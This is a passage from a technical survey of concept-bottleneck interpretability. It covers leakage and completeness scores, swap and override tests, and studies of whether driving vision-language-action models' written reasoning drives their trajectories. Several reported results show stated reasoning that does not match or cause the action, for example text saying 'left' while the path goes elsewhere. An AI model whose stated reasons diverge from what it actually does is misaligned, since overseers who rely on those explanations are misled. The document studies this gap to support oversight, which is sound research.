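The conditional measure and the concept-task score can disagree without either being wrong. In an artificial task from Parisini and colleagues, the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is true. The true values of the two concepts determine the answer, so the conditional measure is zero. But when the concept loss had a low weight, the predicted value of the first concept was almost enough on its own to reveal the answer. If the concepts were independent and each true half the time, the first concept's true value would supply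 0.31 of the answer's 0.81 bits. A predicted value that supplied all 0.81 bits would have a concept-task score of 0.62. Nothing from outside the list of concepts has entered the model, but a reader who takes the first value to mean only the first concept would be mistaken.

Concept-task leakage has blind spots of its own:

- Averaging dilutes it. If one concept out of 112 scores one third and the rest score zero, the model's score is 0.003. The separate scores for each concept would still reveal the problem.
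- Errors can hide it. A head that often misjudges obstacles loses information about the action, and a leak about the floor can make up the difference.
- It examines one concept at a time. Suppose the last digit of one prediction is a random 0 or 1, and the last digit of another equals the first when the floor is dry and differs from it when the floor is wet. Neither digit alone says anything about the floor, and neither says anything about the other, so both of the scores above are zero. A policy that compares the digits knows the state of the floor.

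The conditional measure would detect the last of these codes, provided that its classifier could learn to read it.

### How the scores perform on trained models

Parisini and colleagues checked their leakage scores against a test that gives the final part of a classifier true concept values instead of predicted ones. The test measures how much less accurate that part is than one trained on true values. They paired models that looked the same by ordinary measures. The leakage scores distinguished two models that both predicted every concept and label correctly on a dataset of generated 3D shapes. In the test, one of these models lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points.

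Across many models on eight datasets, concept-task leakage correlated with this loss at between 0.49 and 0.84. It correlated more strongly with the loss than an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did on all eight datasets. Inter-concept leakage had correlations from 0.41 to 0.86 and did better than the older measure on only five. At the low end of these ranges, the scores leave most of the variation in loss between models unexplained.

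The benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows how a leakage score can mislead. It uses generated pictures of cartoon robots that belong to two fictional types. The models classify the pictures and do not act. Because the researchers wrote the rule that assigns the types, they know exactly which concepts matter. They trained four kinds of model once each on the same 12 concepts and computed both leakage scores.

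| Model | What its final part reads | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | one value per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | one vector per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic model | one sampled vector per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | the image, until someone corrects a concept | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

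The energy-based model has a leakage score near zero. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that this is because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept values don't need to carry extra information, since the final part of the model doesn't use them. Someone who chose a model by its leakage score would therefore choose the one whose readable predictions explain the least about its output.

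The same benchmark also contains the opposite case, in which a model carries information but hardly uses it. Whether a robot has pointy or flat feet affects its type, but the concepts named only the six of ten foot shapes that appeared in training. In the concept embedding model, a probe could distinguish pointy from flat feet among the four unnamed shapes with at least 99 percent accuracy. The final part of the network responded much less to that difference than to the same difference among the named shapes. A score that measures the information in the vectors therefore doesn't show whether the next part of the network has learned to use it.

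*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, includes a test that trains a classifier on concept labels shuffled between images. A classifier that works only through its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Model | Accuracy after training on shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|
| Latent-class model, yes-or-no values | 1.0% |
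| Ordinary hard bottleneck, yes-or-no values | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck (LF-CBM), continuous values | 65.3% |

LF-CBM also scored about 65 percent with the real labels, so its 892 named concepts added essentially nothing to its accuracy beyond what meaningless ones could.

This test should also expose a model like the energy-based one, since a classifier that reads the image directly can stay accurate when its concepts are nonsense. The test's weakness is that it requires retraining, so it measures what a design can do with useless labels, and the copy trained on real labels may rely on its concepts more. An equivalent test for an agent would train it on concept labels from random moments of play and check whether it still earned more than an agent that can't see. Each attempt would take a full training run.

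### Complete concepts that an agent ignores

A list of concepts can contain everything needed to predict an action without helping to produce it. Three versions of the corridor robot show the difference. In all three, the obstacle report is a plain yes or no and is always correct.

| Robot | Completeness, τ | Effect of changing "no" to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Stops if the report says "yes"; otherwise a side channel for the floor sets its speed | 0.67 | it stops |
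| Has one speed and stops if the report says "yes" | 1 | it stops |
| Has one speed and stops if its own camera features indicate an obstacle, ignoring the report | 1 | none |

The first robot uses an incomplete concept, while the third has a complete concept but doesn't use it. The second and third robots behave identically in every corridor, and no score computed from their concepts and actions could distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires changing something inside the network, such as overwriting the report, or switching off the side channel to compute the Sidechannel Independence Score.

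Debot and Marra's exclusive-or example had the same problem. Their appendix gives a simpler example, a linear model whose only nonzero weight is on a side-channel value. If the model's concepts are enough for the task, τ equals 1.

This happens because, in the score's numerator, a second model reconstructs the side-channel values from the concepts. If the side channel only repeats information in the concepts, the reconstruction succeeds and nothing appears to be missing.

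The other case is the side channel that supplies a logic rule for each input. When five concepts are all true, a rule that requires all five gives the same correct answer as a rule that always outputs "yes", and τ can be high with either rule.

A person who knows the concepts can still work out what the model will do as long as such a side channel agrees with them, but the two can disagree. For example, the third robot's camera features might fail in a dark corridor where its obstacle report still worked, so the robot would keep driving while the operator saw "obstacle: yes".

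Some designers train the side channel to be independent of the concepts, as Zabounidis and colleagues did by discouraging correlation. Debot and Marra argue that this is neither enough nor necessary. An independent side channel can still carry everything the concepts leave out, and a side channel full of concept information does no harm if the final part ignores it. Independence can also reduce accuracy. If the side channel has to select which rule to apply, and all the relevant information is in the concepts, an independent side channel can only select at random.

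### What changes when the output is an action

These scores come from work on classifiers and count every error equally, but some of an agent's mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that driving at full speed on a wet floor loses the corridor robot 10 points and driving slowly on a dry floor loses it 1. A policy that knows only about obstacles has to use one speed in every clear corridor. Either speed agrees with the best action 75 percent of the time, but full speed loses 2.5 points per corridor on average and the slow speed loses 0.25. Neither agreement on actions nor H(A | C) reflects this tenfold difference.

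The average also depends on which situations the agent meets. If the floor is wet only once in a hundred corridors, H(A | C) falls from 0.5 bits to 0.04, τ rises to 0.96, and a policy given only information about obstacles can be right 99.5 percent of the time while driving at full speed over every wet floor. With the costs above, this policy also has the best average return. An overseer who worries about skidding would have to compute completeness separately for wet floors, which requires knowing in advance that they matter.

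In the benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, a completeness score computed on the training pictures would not have shown that the concepts missed some foot shapes in the test pictures. Each of the six foot shapes in the training pictures had its own concept, so the concepts showed whether each robot had pointy feet. In the test pictures, 40 percent of the robots had one of four other shapes, for which every foot concept was false. With every concept corrected, the ordinary bottleneck classified 77 percent of those robots correctly, compared with 92 percent of the rest.

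An agent causes some of these changes itself, because its actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a policy restricted to the concepts agrees with the original agent on 99 percent of the agent's recorded steps. If disagreements are independent, the chance of 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After the first disagreement, the restricted policy may reach situations that the recordings don't contain, so measuring its return requires running it in the environment.

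Designers can take costs into account when they choose the concepts. A concept is relevant to decisions if dropping it would merge situations that call for different actions, and the value function Q of reinforcement learning gives the price of each merger. Let Q\* be the value of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards. For a given list of concepts, the policy π must treat all states with the same concept values alike. Let ε be the most it gives up in any state by not taking the best action there:

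ε = max over s of [max over a of Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π(s))]

The total loss then has a limit. In any state, the policy loses at most ε through its present choice, plus γ times whatever it will lose from the next state onwards. If L is the largest total loss from any state, then L ≤ ε + γL, and so

L ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

Suppose the corridor robot's candidate concepts are obstacles, wet floors and wall colour, and its speed in one corridor doesn't affect the next. Stopping in a clear corridor loses 5 points, and a collision loses far more. Without the obstacle concept, the safest policy is to stop everywhere, so ε = 5. Without the floor concept, the robot can drive slowly in every clear corridor, so ε = 1. Dropping wall colour loses nothing, so ε = 0. With γ = 0.9, the limits on the total loss are 50, 10 and 0 points, so wall colour should be dropped first and wet floors second. A ranking by entropy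 would also rate wall colour least important, but it would score a choice between two nearly equal actions the same as a choice between safety and a crash.

The limit is a worst case and is often loose. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 1 allows a loss of 100 points, even if the state that causes the loss occurs only once a year. Designers rarely know Q\*, so they have to use a trained agent's estimates, which are least reliable in states the agent has seldom visited. The calculation also assumes that the policy receives the true concept values and acts on nothing else.

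## Swapping and removing predictions to see what the action follows

To test whether a policy uses its predictions, an experimenter can change one input to the policy, leave the rest alone and check whether the action changes. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, designed three such tests for image classifiers with a residual. Some of these researchers also built the tag-playing robots.

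### Three swap tests

In one test, the experimenter replaces a model's predicted concepts with the true ones. In a second, the model receives the concepts it predicted for a different, randomly chosen input. In a third, it keeps its own concepts but receives the residual from a different input. The table shows what should happen to accuracy if the model uses its concepts and its residual holds only information that the concepts lack.

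| Test | Complete concepts | Incomplete but useful concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | matches a strict bottleneck given true concepts | beats a strict bottleneck given true concepts |
| Random concepts | falls to about chance | falls, by an amount that depends on the residual |
| Random residual | stays the same | falls |

The 100 classes in CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five, and Zabounidis and colleagues used the group as the concept. How far accuracy falls when the group is wrong depends on what the residual holds. If it holds only a position within the group, such as "third of five", a wrong group makes the answer wrong almost every time, but if it identifies the class by itself, a wrong group may have little effect.

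When the concepts are useless for the task, replacing them with random ones should have no effect, while replacing the residual with a random one should reduce accuracy to about chance.

Four versions of the corridor robot show how to read the results. Each reports obstacles correctly in 90 percent of corridors. Two have a single speed and only have to choose whether to stop, so their one concept is complete. The other two also slow down on wet floors, which they detect without error through the side channel. The robots that ignore their report detect obstacles through the side channel instead, also with 90 percent accuracy. The table gives the share of corridors in which each robot acts correctly.

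| Robot | Normal | True report | Random report | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speed, uses its report | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One speed, ignores its report | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two speeds, uses its report | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Two speeds, ignores its report | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

A report from another corridor is correct half the time by chance, so a score of 0.50 in that column means the robot depends completely on the report. A random side channel lowers the scores of both two-speed robots, because even the one that uses its report needs to know about the floor. So when concepts are incomplete, a lower score in this test isn't evidence that a model ignores them. If the reports had been perfect, replacing them with the truth would not have affected any of the robots.

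### Correct concepts can help a model that hardly uses them

Zabounidis and colleagues trained the final part of their classifiers on true concepts. The task loss could adjust only the residual, so it did not push the concept outputs to carry extra information. In one dataset, the bird photographs, they gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, which made the concepts complete. The results are averages over three training runs.

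| Model | Normal | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Plain residual | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Residual with a penalty on correlation | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Residual with whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Residual with a penalty on shared information | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The plain residual model's accuracy depended more on its residual than on its concepts. Using concepts from a random bird lowered accuracy by only 4 points, while using a random residual lowered it by 75. Supplying the true concepts raised accuracy from 0.79 to 0.93, so that test alone could suggest that the model depended mainly on its concepts.

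Both results are possible because the final part for this dataset is a single layer, which adds the contributions of the concepts and the residual. If the residual supports two similar sparrows almost equally, the true concepts can add enough support for the right one to make it the answer. Concepts from a random gull add support for gulls, but the residual gives gulls so little support that the answer stays the same.

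Improvement after correction therefore shows that the concepts have some influence, not that the model relies on them for most of its answers. Debot and Marra point out more generally that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel still carries much of the information it needs for the task. Their penalty on side-channel use did make models respond better to corrections, but a good response doesn't show that a model makes little use of its side channel.

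Testing a model with wrong concept values gives evidence of whether it uses its concepts that correct values alone don't provide. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) measures both the gain from correct concepts and the loss from incorrect ones. One of its classifiers improved more than another when given correct concepts, but this could have meant only that its bottleneck had more capacity. The same classifier also lost more accuracy when every concept was wrong, which the paper argues would not have happened if it had bypassed its concepts as much as before.

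By this standard, the penalty on shared information changed the bird classifier greatly. Replacing the penalized model's concepts with random ones lowered its accuracy by 57 points. Replacing its residual with a random one still lowered accuracy by 32 points, even though the concepts were enough to identify the species. The penalty therefore reduced the model's reliance on the residual but did not eliminate it.

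### Separating the residual from the concepts

A plain residual can hold a copy of the concepts, because nothing in its training discourages that. Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways to prevent it.

One adds a penalty on correlation to the loss. For a batch of b images, let C be the table of concept values and R the table of residual values:

Cov = CᵀR / b

L_decorr = Σ_{i≠j} (Cov_ij)²

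Each entry of Cov measures how one concept varies with one residual value, and the penalty pushes the entries towards zero. (As written, the formula exempts pairs with the same index, such as the third concept and the third residual value, though nothing makes those pairs special.)

Whitening instead transforms the concept and residual values together so that none of them correlate:

X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

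X contains all the values, μ contains their averages, and D and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The method approaches this result in steps. Full whitening can disrupt training, so designers can stop early, for example after two steps. Unlike the correlation penalty, whitening also removes correlations among the concepts themselves.

Neither method can detect every kind of copy. For example, suppose two independent concepts each take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and a residual value is their product. The residual doesn't correlate with either concept, but the two concepts together determine it exactly.

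The third method penalizes mutual information, which would detect this. An extra network q learns to predict the residual from the concepts, and the penalty compares its success on matched and mismatched pairs:

L_MI = E_matched[log q(r | c)] − E_mismatched[log q(r | c)]

If the concepts reveal nothing about the residual, q does equally well on both kinds of pair and the penalty is zero.

On CIFAR-100, where the concepts are incomplete, all four models with a residual scored 0.60 in normal use. With random groups in place of the predicted ones, the plain model and both correlation-based models scored 0.59, but the model with the information penalty fell to 0.08. With the true groups, the model with the penalty rose to 0.83 and the plain model to only 0.72. With a random residual, the model with the penalty scored 0.11, the same as a strict bottleneck in normal use.

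The knee x-ray results show why it helps to run all the tests. With random concepts, the whitened model's score fell to 0.38 and that of the model with the information penalty fell to 0.40. A strict bottleneck scored 0.39, so both models appeared to depend fully on their concepts. But a random residual lowered the whitened model's score from 0.71 to 0.56, which suggests that it also relied on its residual. The other model's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.66.

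The information penalty lowered normal accuracy by 3 points on the birds and 5 on the knees. It can also make a model depend on concepts that are better ignored. In another version of the bird dataset, each photograph kept its original, noisy labels. The plain model largely ignored the concepts, losing only 2 points when it received random ones. Ignoring them was reasonable, since a strict bottleneck became less accurate when given the supposedly true labels. With the penalty, the model lost 19 points when given random concepts and gained 2 when given the supposedly true ones.

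Measuring the shared information directly may not reliably replace the swap tests. For CIFAR-100 models with 8 to 32 residual values, estimated mutual information accounted for 79 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy after correction, while correlation accounted for at most 13 percent. On the bird data, neither measure was consistently better.

### Overrides in a program that plays Go

The available tests on acting agents are less complete. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experimenters corrected a random subset of the concepts that agents predicted in four environments. They had trained the policies and concept predictors for less time than usual so that there would be mistakes to correct. With these corrections, agents whose concepts an algorithm had selected for their relevance to decisions earned more reward than agents with any other selection: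 40 percent more in pole balancing, 87 percent more in a simple grid world and 0.5 percent more in Boxing. Corrections can matter much more in one environment than in another, but the experiment had no random swaps, so its results have the same limitation as the bird classifier's improvement.

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, inserted wrong values instead. Pravetz first trained an agent to play Go on a 7×7 board. A clustering program then sorted the agent's internal states into 64 groups, which Pravetz calls concepts, and a new policy learned to choose moves from the group number alone. The groups have no labels, so an operator would learn that the agent is in group 16 but not what that means.

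In 500 board positions, Pravetz replaced the group number with each of five others. The move changed in 69.4 percent of these 2,500 overrides. The policy receives only the group number, so the number had to have some effect, but this result also shows that different groups usually lead to different moves. Pravetz suggests that some positions leave so few legal moves that the group matters less. If so, the list of legal moves is a small side channel, because it depends on the board and not on the group.

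Pravetz also disabled groups one at a time by making the agent play a random legal move whenever the chosen group came up. The original agent won every game against GnuGo, an established Go program. Each figure below comes from 500 games.

| Disabled group | Share of positions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| 29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Disabling group 16 lowered performance by 48.2 points, five times as much as disabling group 47, even though group 47 was active twice as often. How often a concept is active is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects performance.

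But the 48 points measure the harm of playing at random in those positions, and a policy without the group number could do better than that. In another of Pravetz's experiments, a faulty matching method assigned every group to the same one, so the resulting policy had the same preferences in every position. It still won 97.2 percent of its games against GnuGo. Since a policy can beat this opponent with almost no information about the board, the win rate is a poor measure of how much information any group supplies.

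In the Atari game Breakout, the groups supplied too little information to play well. A policy that received only the group number earned 0.3 points of reward per life, the same as random play, while the original agent earned 15.1. Pravetz explains that the groups came from the features of still frames, which don't show where the ball is heading.

### Overrides in teams of agents

Grupen's agents also act through a bottleneck, but their concepts have labels, such as the position and orientation of each teammate. Grupen overrode these predictions for whole episodes and measured the loss of reward:

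loss = E[Σ r_t with the predicted value] − E[Σ r_t with the replacement]

In a game where two agents cook and deliver tomato soup, Grupen overrode everything each agent predicted about its teammate. When both sides of the kitchen had ingredients and tools, this ruined the performance of a pair in which one agent fetched tomatoes and the other carried dishes. It did not lower the reward of another pair, whose agents had learned to cook separately. When a barrier split the kitchen and the agents had to pass items to each other, every pair's reward dropped to nearly zero.

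Grupen then overrode one prediction at a time in a pair of agents that worked together. Only the prediction of the teammate's orientation mattered. When Grupen trained new agents without that concept, they came to depend mainly on whether the teammate was holding soup. So the concept a policy relies on can depend on which concepts the designers included, not only on what the task requires.

The same method can identify an agent that contributes nothing. If an agent's work matters, overriding its predictions about itself should reduce the team's reward. In one pair, an agent stood still for the whole episode, and overriding its predictions about itself did not change the reward.

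In Capture the Flag, Grupen used overrides to identify the agents' roles during training. One agent on the red team depended on its predictions about itself, the blue attacker and its own flag, while its teammate depended on predictions about both flags and every other player. Grupen inferred that the first was a defender and the second an attacker, and recordings of the game confirmed this.

Overrides can also affect agents that don't rely on the overridden prediction. In Clean Up, agents collect fruit that grows only if someone cleans a river. The rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together under different overrides, which looked like cooperation. To check, Grupen recorded the outcomes of each override i as a list of numbers xᵢ and used a method called the lasso to express it through the outcomes X of the other overrides:

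minimize ‖xᵢ − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖₁

The second term keeps most of the weights β at zero, so the nonzero weights show which overrides have similar effects. The analysis found no link between the two agents' predictions about each other. Agent 1 used the river's pollution and the orientation of agent 4, which cleaned the river, to work out where fruit would appear. Without either prediction, agent 1 collided with agent 2, and both lost reward.

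Grupen also replaced all the predictions in Clean Up with their true values. Reward fell slightly, which Grupen took as a sign of little leakage. That is plausible, but true values also correct the agents' mistakes, which should raise reward and could offset the loss from erasing any leaked information.

### When an override misleads

These tests assume that a network responds to an altered value as it would to the same value arising naturally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this a condition of faithfulness. By its definition, an explanation must predict the effect of an intervention to within a chosen tolerance ξ:

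|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The intervention must also stay within what training covered. A test that removes words from a prompt is valid only if the model saw prompts with masked words during training. A test that overwrites a concept must use values within the concept's normal range or values sampled during training.

Setting a prediction to zero, the simplest replacement Grupen describes, can violate this condition. If the concept is the distance to a teammate, zero means both agents are in the same place, which may never have happened in training. The policy might then fail because the input is unfamiliar, and the experimenter would overestimate how much the policy relies on the concept.

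Grupen checked for this in the soup game. The orientation prediction has a score for each of four directions. Grupen made a familiar replacement by averaging the scores an agent had produced when its teammate faced the most common direction, then made unfamiliar ones by moving those averaged scores to other directions. Reward fell with both kinds, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the result.

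Kalampalikis and colleagues trained their model with its side channel off part of the time, so switching the channel off meets the condition.

A familiar value can still form an unfamiliar combination with the others. Suppose the corridor robot reports both whether there is an obstacle and how far away it is. If someone changes "yes" to "no" but leaves the distance at half a metre, the policy receives two contradictory values. Verghese and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the concepts are complete. Unfamiliar combinations could also have affected Grupen's check, since a teammate may often face south but rarely at the northern counter.

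Some classifiers represent the correlations between concepts, so changing one concept can also change the others. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a version that uses a multivariate normal distribution. Changing correlated concepts together should produce more realistic combinations, but the experimenter then can't be sure which change altered the output. Grupen's experiments have the same drawback when they override all the information about a teammate, because they show that the agent uses some of that information but not which part.

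When someone overwrites a concept, a side channel usually keeps its original value. This can create a similar mismatch, as it did for the robot that mistook shadows for obstacles. Verghese and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to rely on particular pairings, including ones that involve its own mistakes.

This affects the bird results unevenly. In training, the final part received true concepts together with the same photograph's residual, so the test with true concepts recreated familiar conditions. The random swaps paired values from different photographs. Such pairs are familiar only if the concepts and the residual are independent, in which case

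p(c, r) = p(c) · p(r)

and every random pairing could have occurred in training. By pushing the model towards independence, the penalty on shared information also makes the swap tests more trustworthy. For the plain residual model, part of the 75-point fall may reflect conflicting inputs. The 4-point fall with random concepts is harder to dismiss, because conflicting inputs would normally make a loss larger.

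Experimenters can reduce the mismatch by exchanging side-channel values only between inputs that have the same concept values. Suppose the two-speed corridor robot is in a clear, dry corridor and receives the side-channel value from a clear, wet one. The policy then receives a combination that occurs in ordinary driving. If the robot slows down, the side channel controls its speed.

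## Driving and robot agents that write their reasons before acting

Many newer driving and robot agents are vision-language-action models. They take in camera images and written instructions, write one or more sentences of reasoning, and then output a movement. The reasoning is an intermediate prediction in words, and an experimenter can overwrite it just like a numerical prediction.

### From images to text to trajectory

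*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA that treats each scene as one long sequence:

[camera images, recent motion of the car, reasoning, trajectory]

The model produces each part from everything before it. A language model reads the images, the car's recent motion and any route instruction, then writes the reasoning one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A second network, the action expert, produces the trajectory as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which cover a little over six seconds. It starts from random numbers and improves them in ten steps:

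a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1 · v(a_t, x, z)

Here t is the progress of the refinement from 0 to 1, z is the reasoning, x is everything the model received before writing the reasoning, and v is the correction that the network computes. Since v depends on both x and z, the images and the speed history can affect the action without going through the text. The action expert reads them from the language model's cache, which stores the internal states the language model computed for each part of the sequence.

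A bottleneck would compute the trajectory from z alone. That would hardly work for driving, because "slow down for the curve" doesn't specify the curve. But with x available, the text may be as redundant as the message in the re-routed duck-search agent, because the model wrote the text from information that the action expert also has.

Other models connect the text and the trajectory differently. AutoVLA continues its text with special tokens that stand for short movements. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, and its planner receives a vector computed from the exchange instead of the words. In both models, the trajectory can still depend on information that isn't in the text.

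### Training without the reasoning

If a model's plans depend on its reasoning, training it without reasoning should make the plans worse. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this with DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples from recorded drives. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the true state of the scene and the path the human driver took. Each example stores the images, the reasoning and the "priors" separately. The priors describe in text the car's current state, recent positions and navigation goal.

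Song and colleagues trained copies of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different parts removed. The table gives their scores for planning the next three seconds of driving. The open-loop score compares the plan with the human driver's path, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows the plan.

| Training data | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
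| Everything | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| No position history | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| No priors | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning didn't change the model's score, and neither did removing both the reasoning and the images. A model that knows a car's speed and recent path can apparently score well by extending that path. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a "byproduct" of training and doesn't cause the plan. Further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate plans didn't change this.

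They also altered the priors of a trained model. Adding a false sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as that velocity would have moved the car. When they mirrored the car's recent path from left to right, the planned manoeuvre switched direction too. In every sample they checked by hand, the reasoning still supported the original direction.

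Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that removing information before training doesn't test a fixed model. A copy trained without reasoning may learn another way to plan equally well, so equal performance wouldn't show whether the copy trained with reasoning uses it. An improvement from training on reasoning wouldn't show this either. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that robots trained on reasoning can keep the improvement when they skip the text at test time. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also attributes the benefit to how reasoning shapes a policy's internal representations during training. So even if reasoning had raised the DriveMind scores, the plans might not have depended on the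 text.

The objection applies to the main comparison, but Song and colleagues also ran one test on a fixed model. When they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. The score was 92.36 when they substituted contradictory images. This model could score well from the priors alone, so the result may not apply to models that learned to use more of their input. An average score can also miss changes to individual paths.

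### Editing the reasoning of a fixed model

Manalu and colleagues measured the paths directly in AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, using two sets of recorded drives, DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 scenes). For each scene, they kept the images and other inputs fixed, edited the model's own reasoning and had it produce a new trajectory.

Two of the edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. Three more changed the decision by having another language model rewrite it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negating it with a template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene.

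Any change in wording might shift the trajectory a little, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore had a language model paraphrase each text and subtracted the paraphrase's effect:

Δ_edit = D(a_edit, a_own) − D(a_paraphrase, a_own)

D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories, and a_own is the trajectory from the model's unedited text. To compare models, they divided Δ by how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results as percentages of that camera effect.

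| Model and test set | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene | Camera effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | −0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 3.28 m |

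Averaged across AutoVLA and ORION, removing the content moved the trajectory by 15.65 percent of the camera effect, while changing the decision moved it by 3.26 percent. These models seem to depend much more on having some text in the usual place than on what the text means. However, rewriting the text did have a noticeable effect on AutoVLA, at 8 to 10 percent.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning had almost no effect, while all three edits that changed the reasoning's meaning shifted the trajectory by 14 to 19 percent. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only when its reasoning was rewritten.

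The camera effect is a convenient unit for measuring the effect of a text edit, but an edit can have a larger effect than that. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and an edit changes "keep speed" to "stop". If the car followed the new text by braking at a steady 2 metres per second squared, its path over 6.4 seconds would differ from the original by about 13.5 metres on average, four times Alpamayo-1.5's camera effect. If it followed a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right", the difference might be less than a metre. An average of 19 percent could therefore mean that the car partly follows the edited text in many scenes or fully follows it in a few. The distance D also has no direction, so it can't distinguish a car that brakes when its text changes to "stop" from one that speeds up.

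Manalu and colleagues also edited every camera view to remove the object that a model's reasoning gave as the cause of its action, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models then wrote new reasoning and planned new trajectories. None of the new reasoning treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on what the cameras show.

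But the trajectory didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's written decision changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, but its trajectory stayed almost the same. Even when the text and the trajectory both change appropriately, the edited images may have caused each change separately, so erasing objects can't establish that the trajectory follows the text.

### Stated direction and actual direction

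In the study's last test, Manalu and colleagues made no edits. They selected scenes in which a model's reasoning committed it to moving left or right, then checked which side its trajectory ended on.

| Model and test set | Scenes in agreement | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not reported |
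| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

By this measure, AutoVLA has high correlational faithfulness, but the edits showed little causal faithfulness. Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the opposite pattern. Its trajectory responds to changes in the text, but the direction it states predicts which side the trajectory ends on no better than chance.

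The endpoint may be a poor measure for Alpamayo, however. A car that covers 64 metres on a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres ends about 4.1 metres to the right of where it would be if it had driven straight. If it keeps half a metre further left to pass a parked van, it still ends 3.6 metres to the right, and the test counts that as a contradiction. The labelling rules in *Alpamayo-R1* also define a nudge as a temporary offset, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane when the trajectory ends. If the shape of the road determines the endpoint and is unrelated to the direction of the nudge, agreement should be about 50 percent, close to what both Alpamayo models scored.

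AutoVLA's endpoints were seven metres apart, so many of its statements probably concerned turns, and the endpoint works well for those. A fairer test for nudges would give the same model "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene and measure the sideways difference between the two trajectories, since the bend would affect both equally.

### Texts that make a car brake

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of bends in the road by comparing what ORION and the Alpamayo models wrote about speed with the speed they commanded in the driving simulator CARLA. When a crossing pedestrian was close, text and action were compatible 92 percent of the time for ORION and 47 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5's figure was lower partly because it slowed early and then kept writing that it should slow down when it was already crawling.

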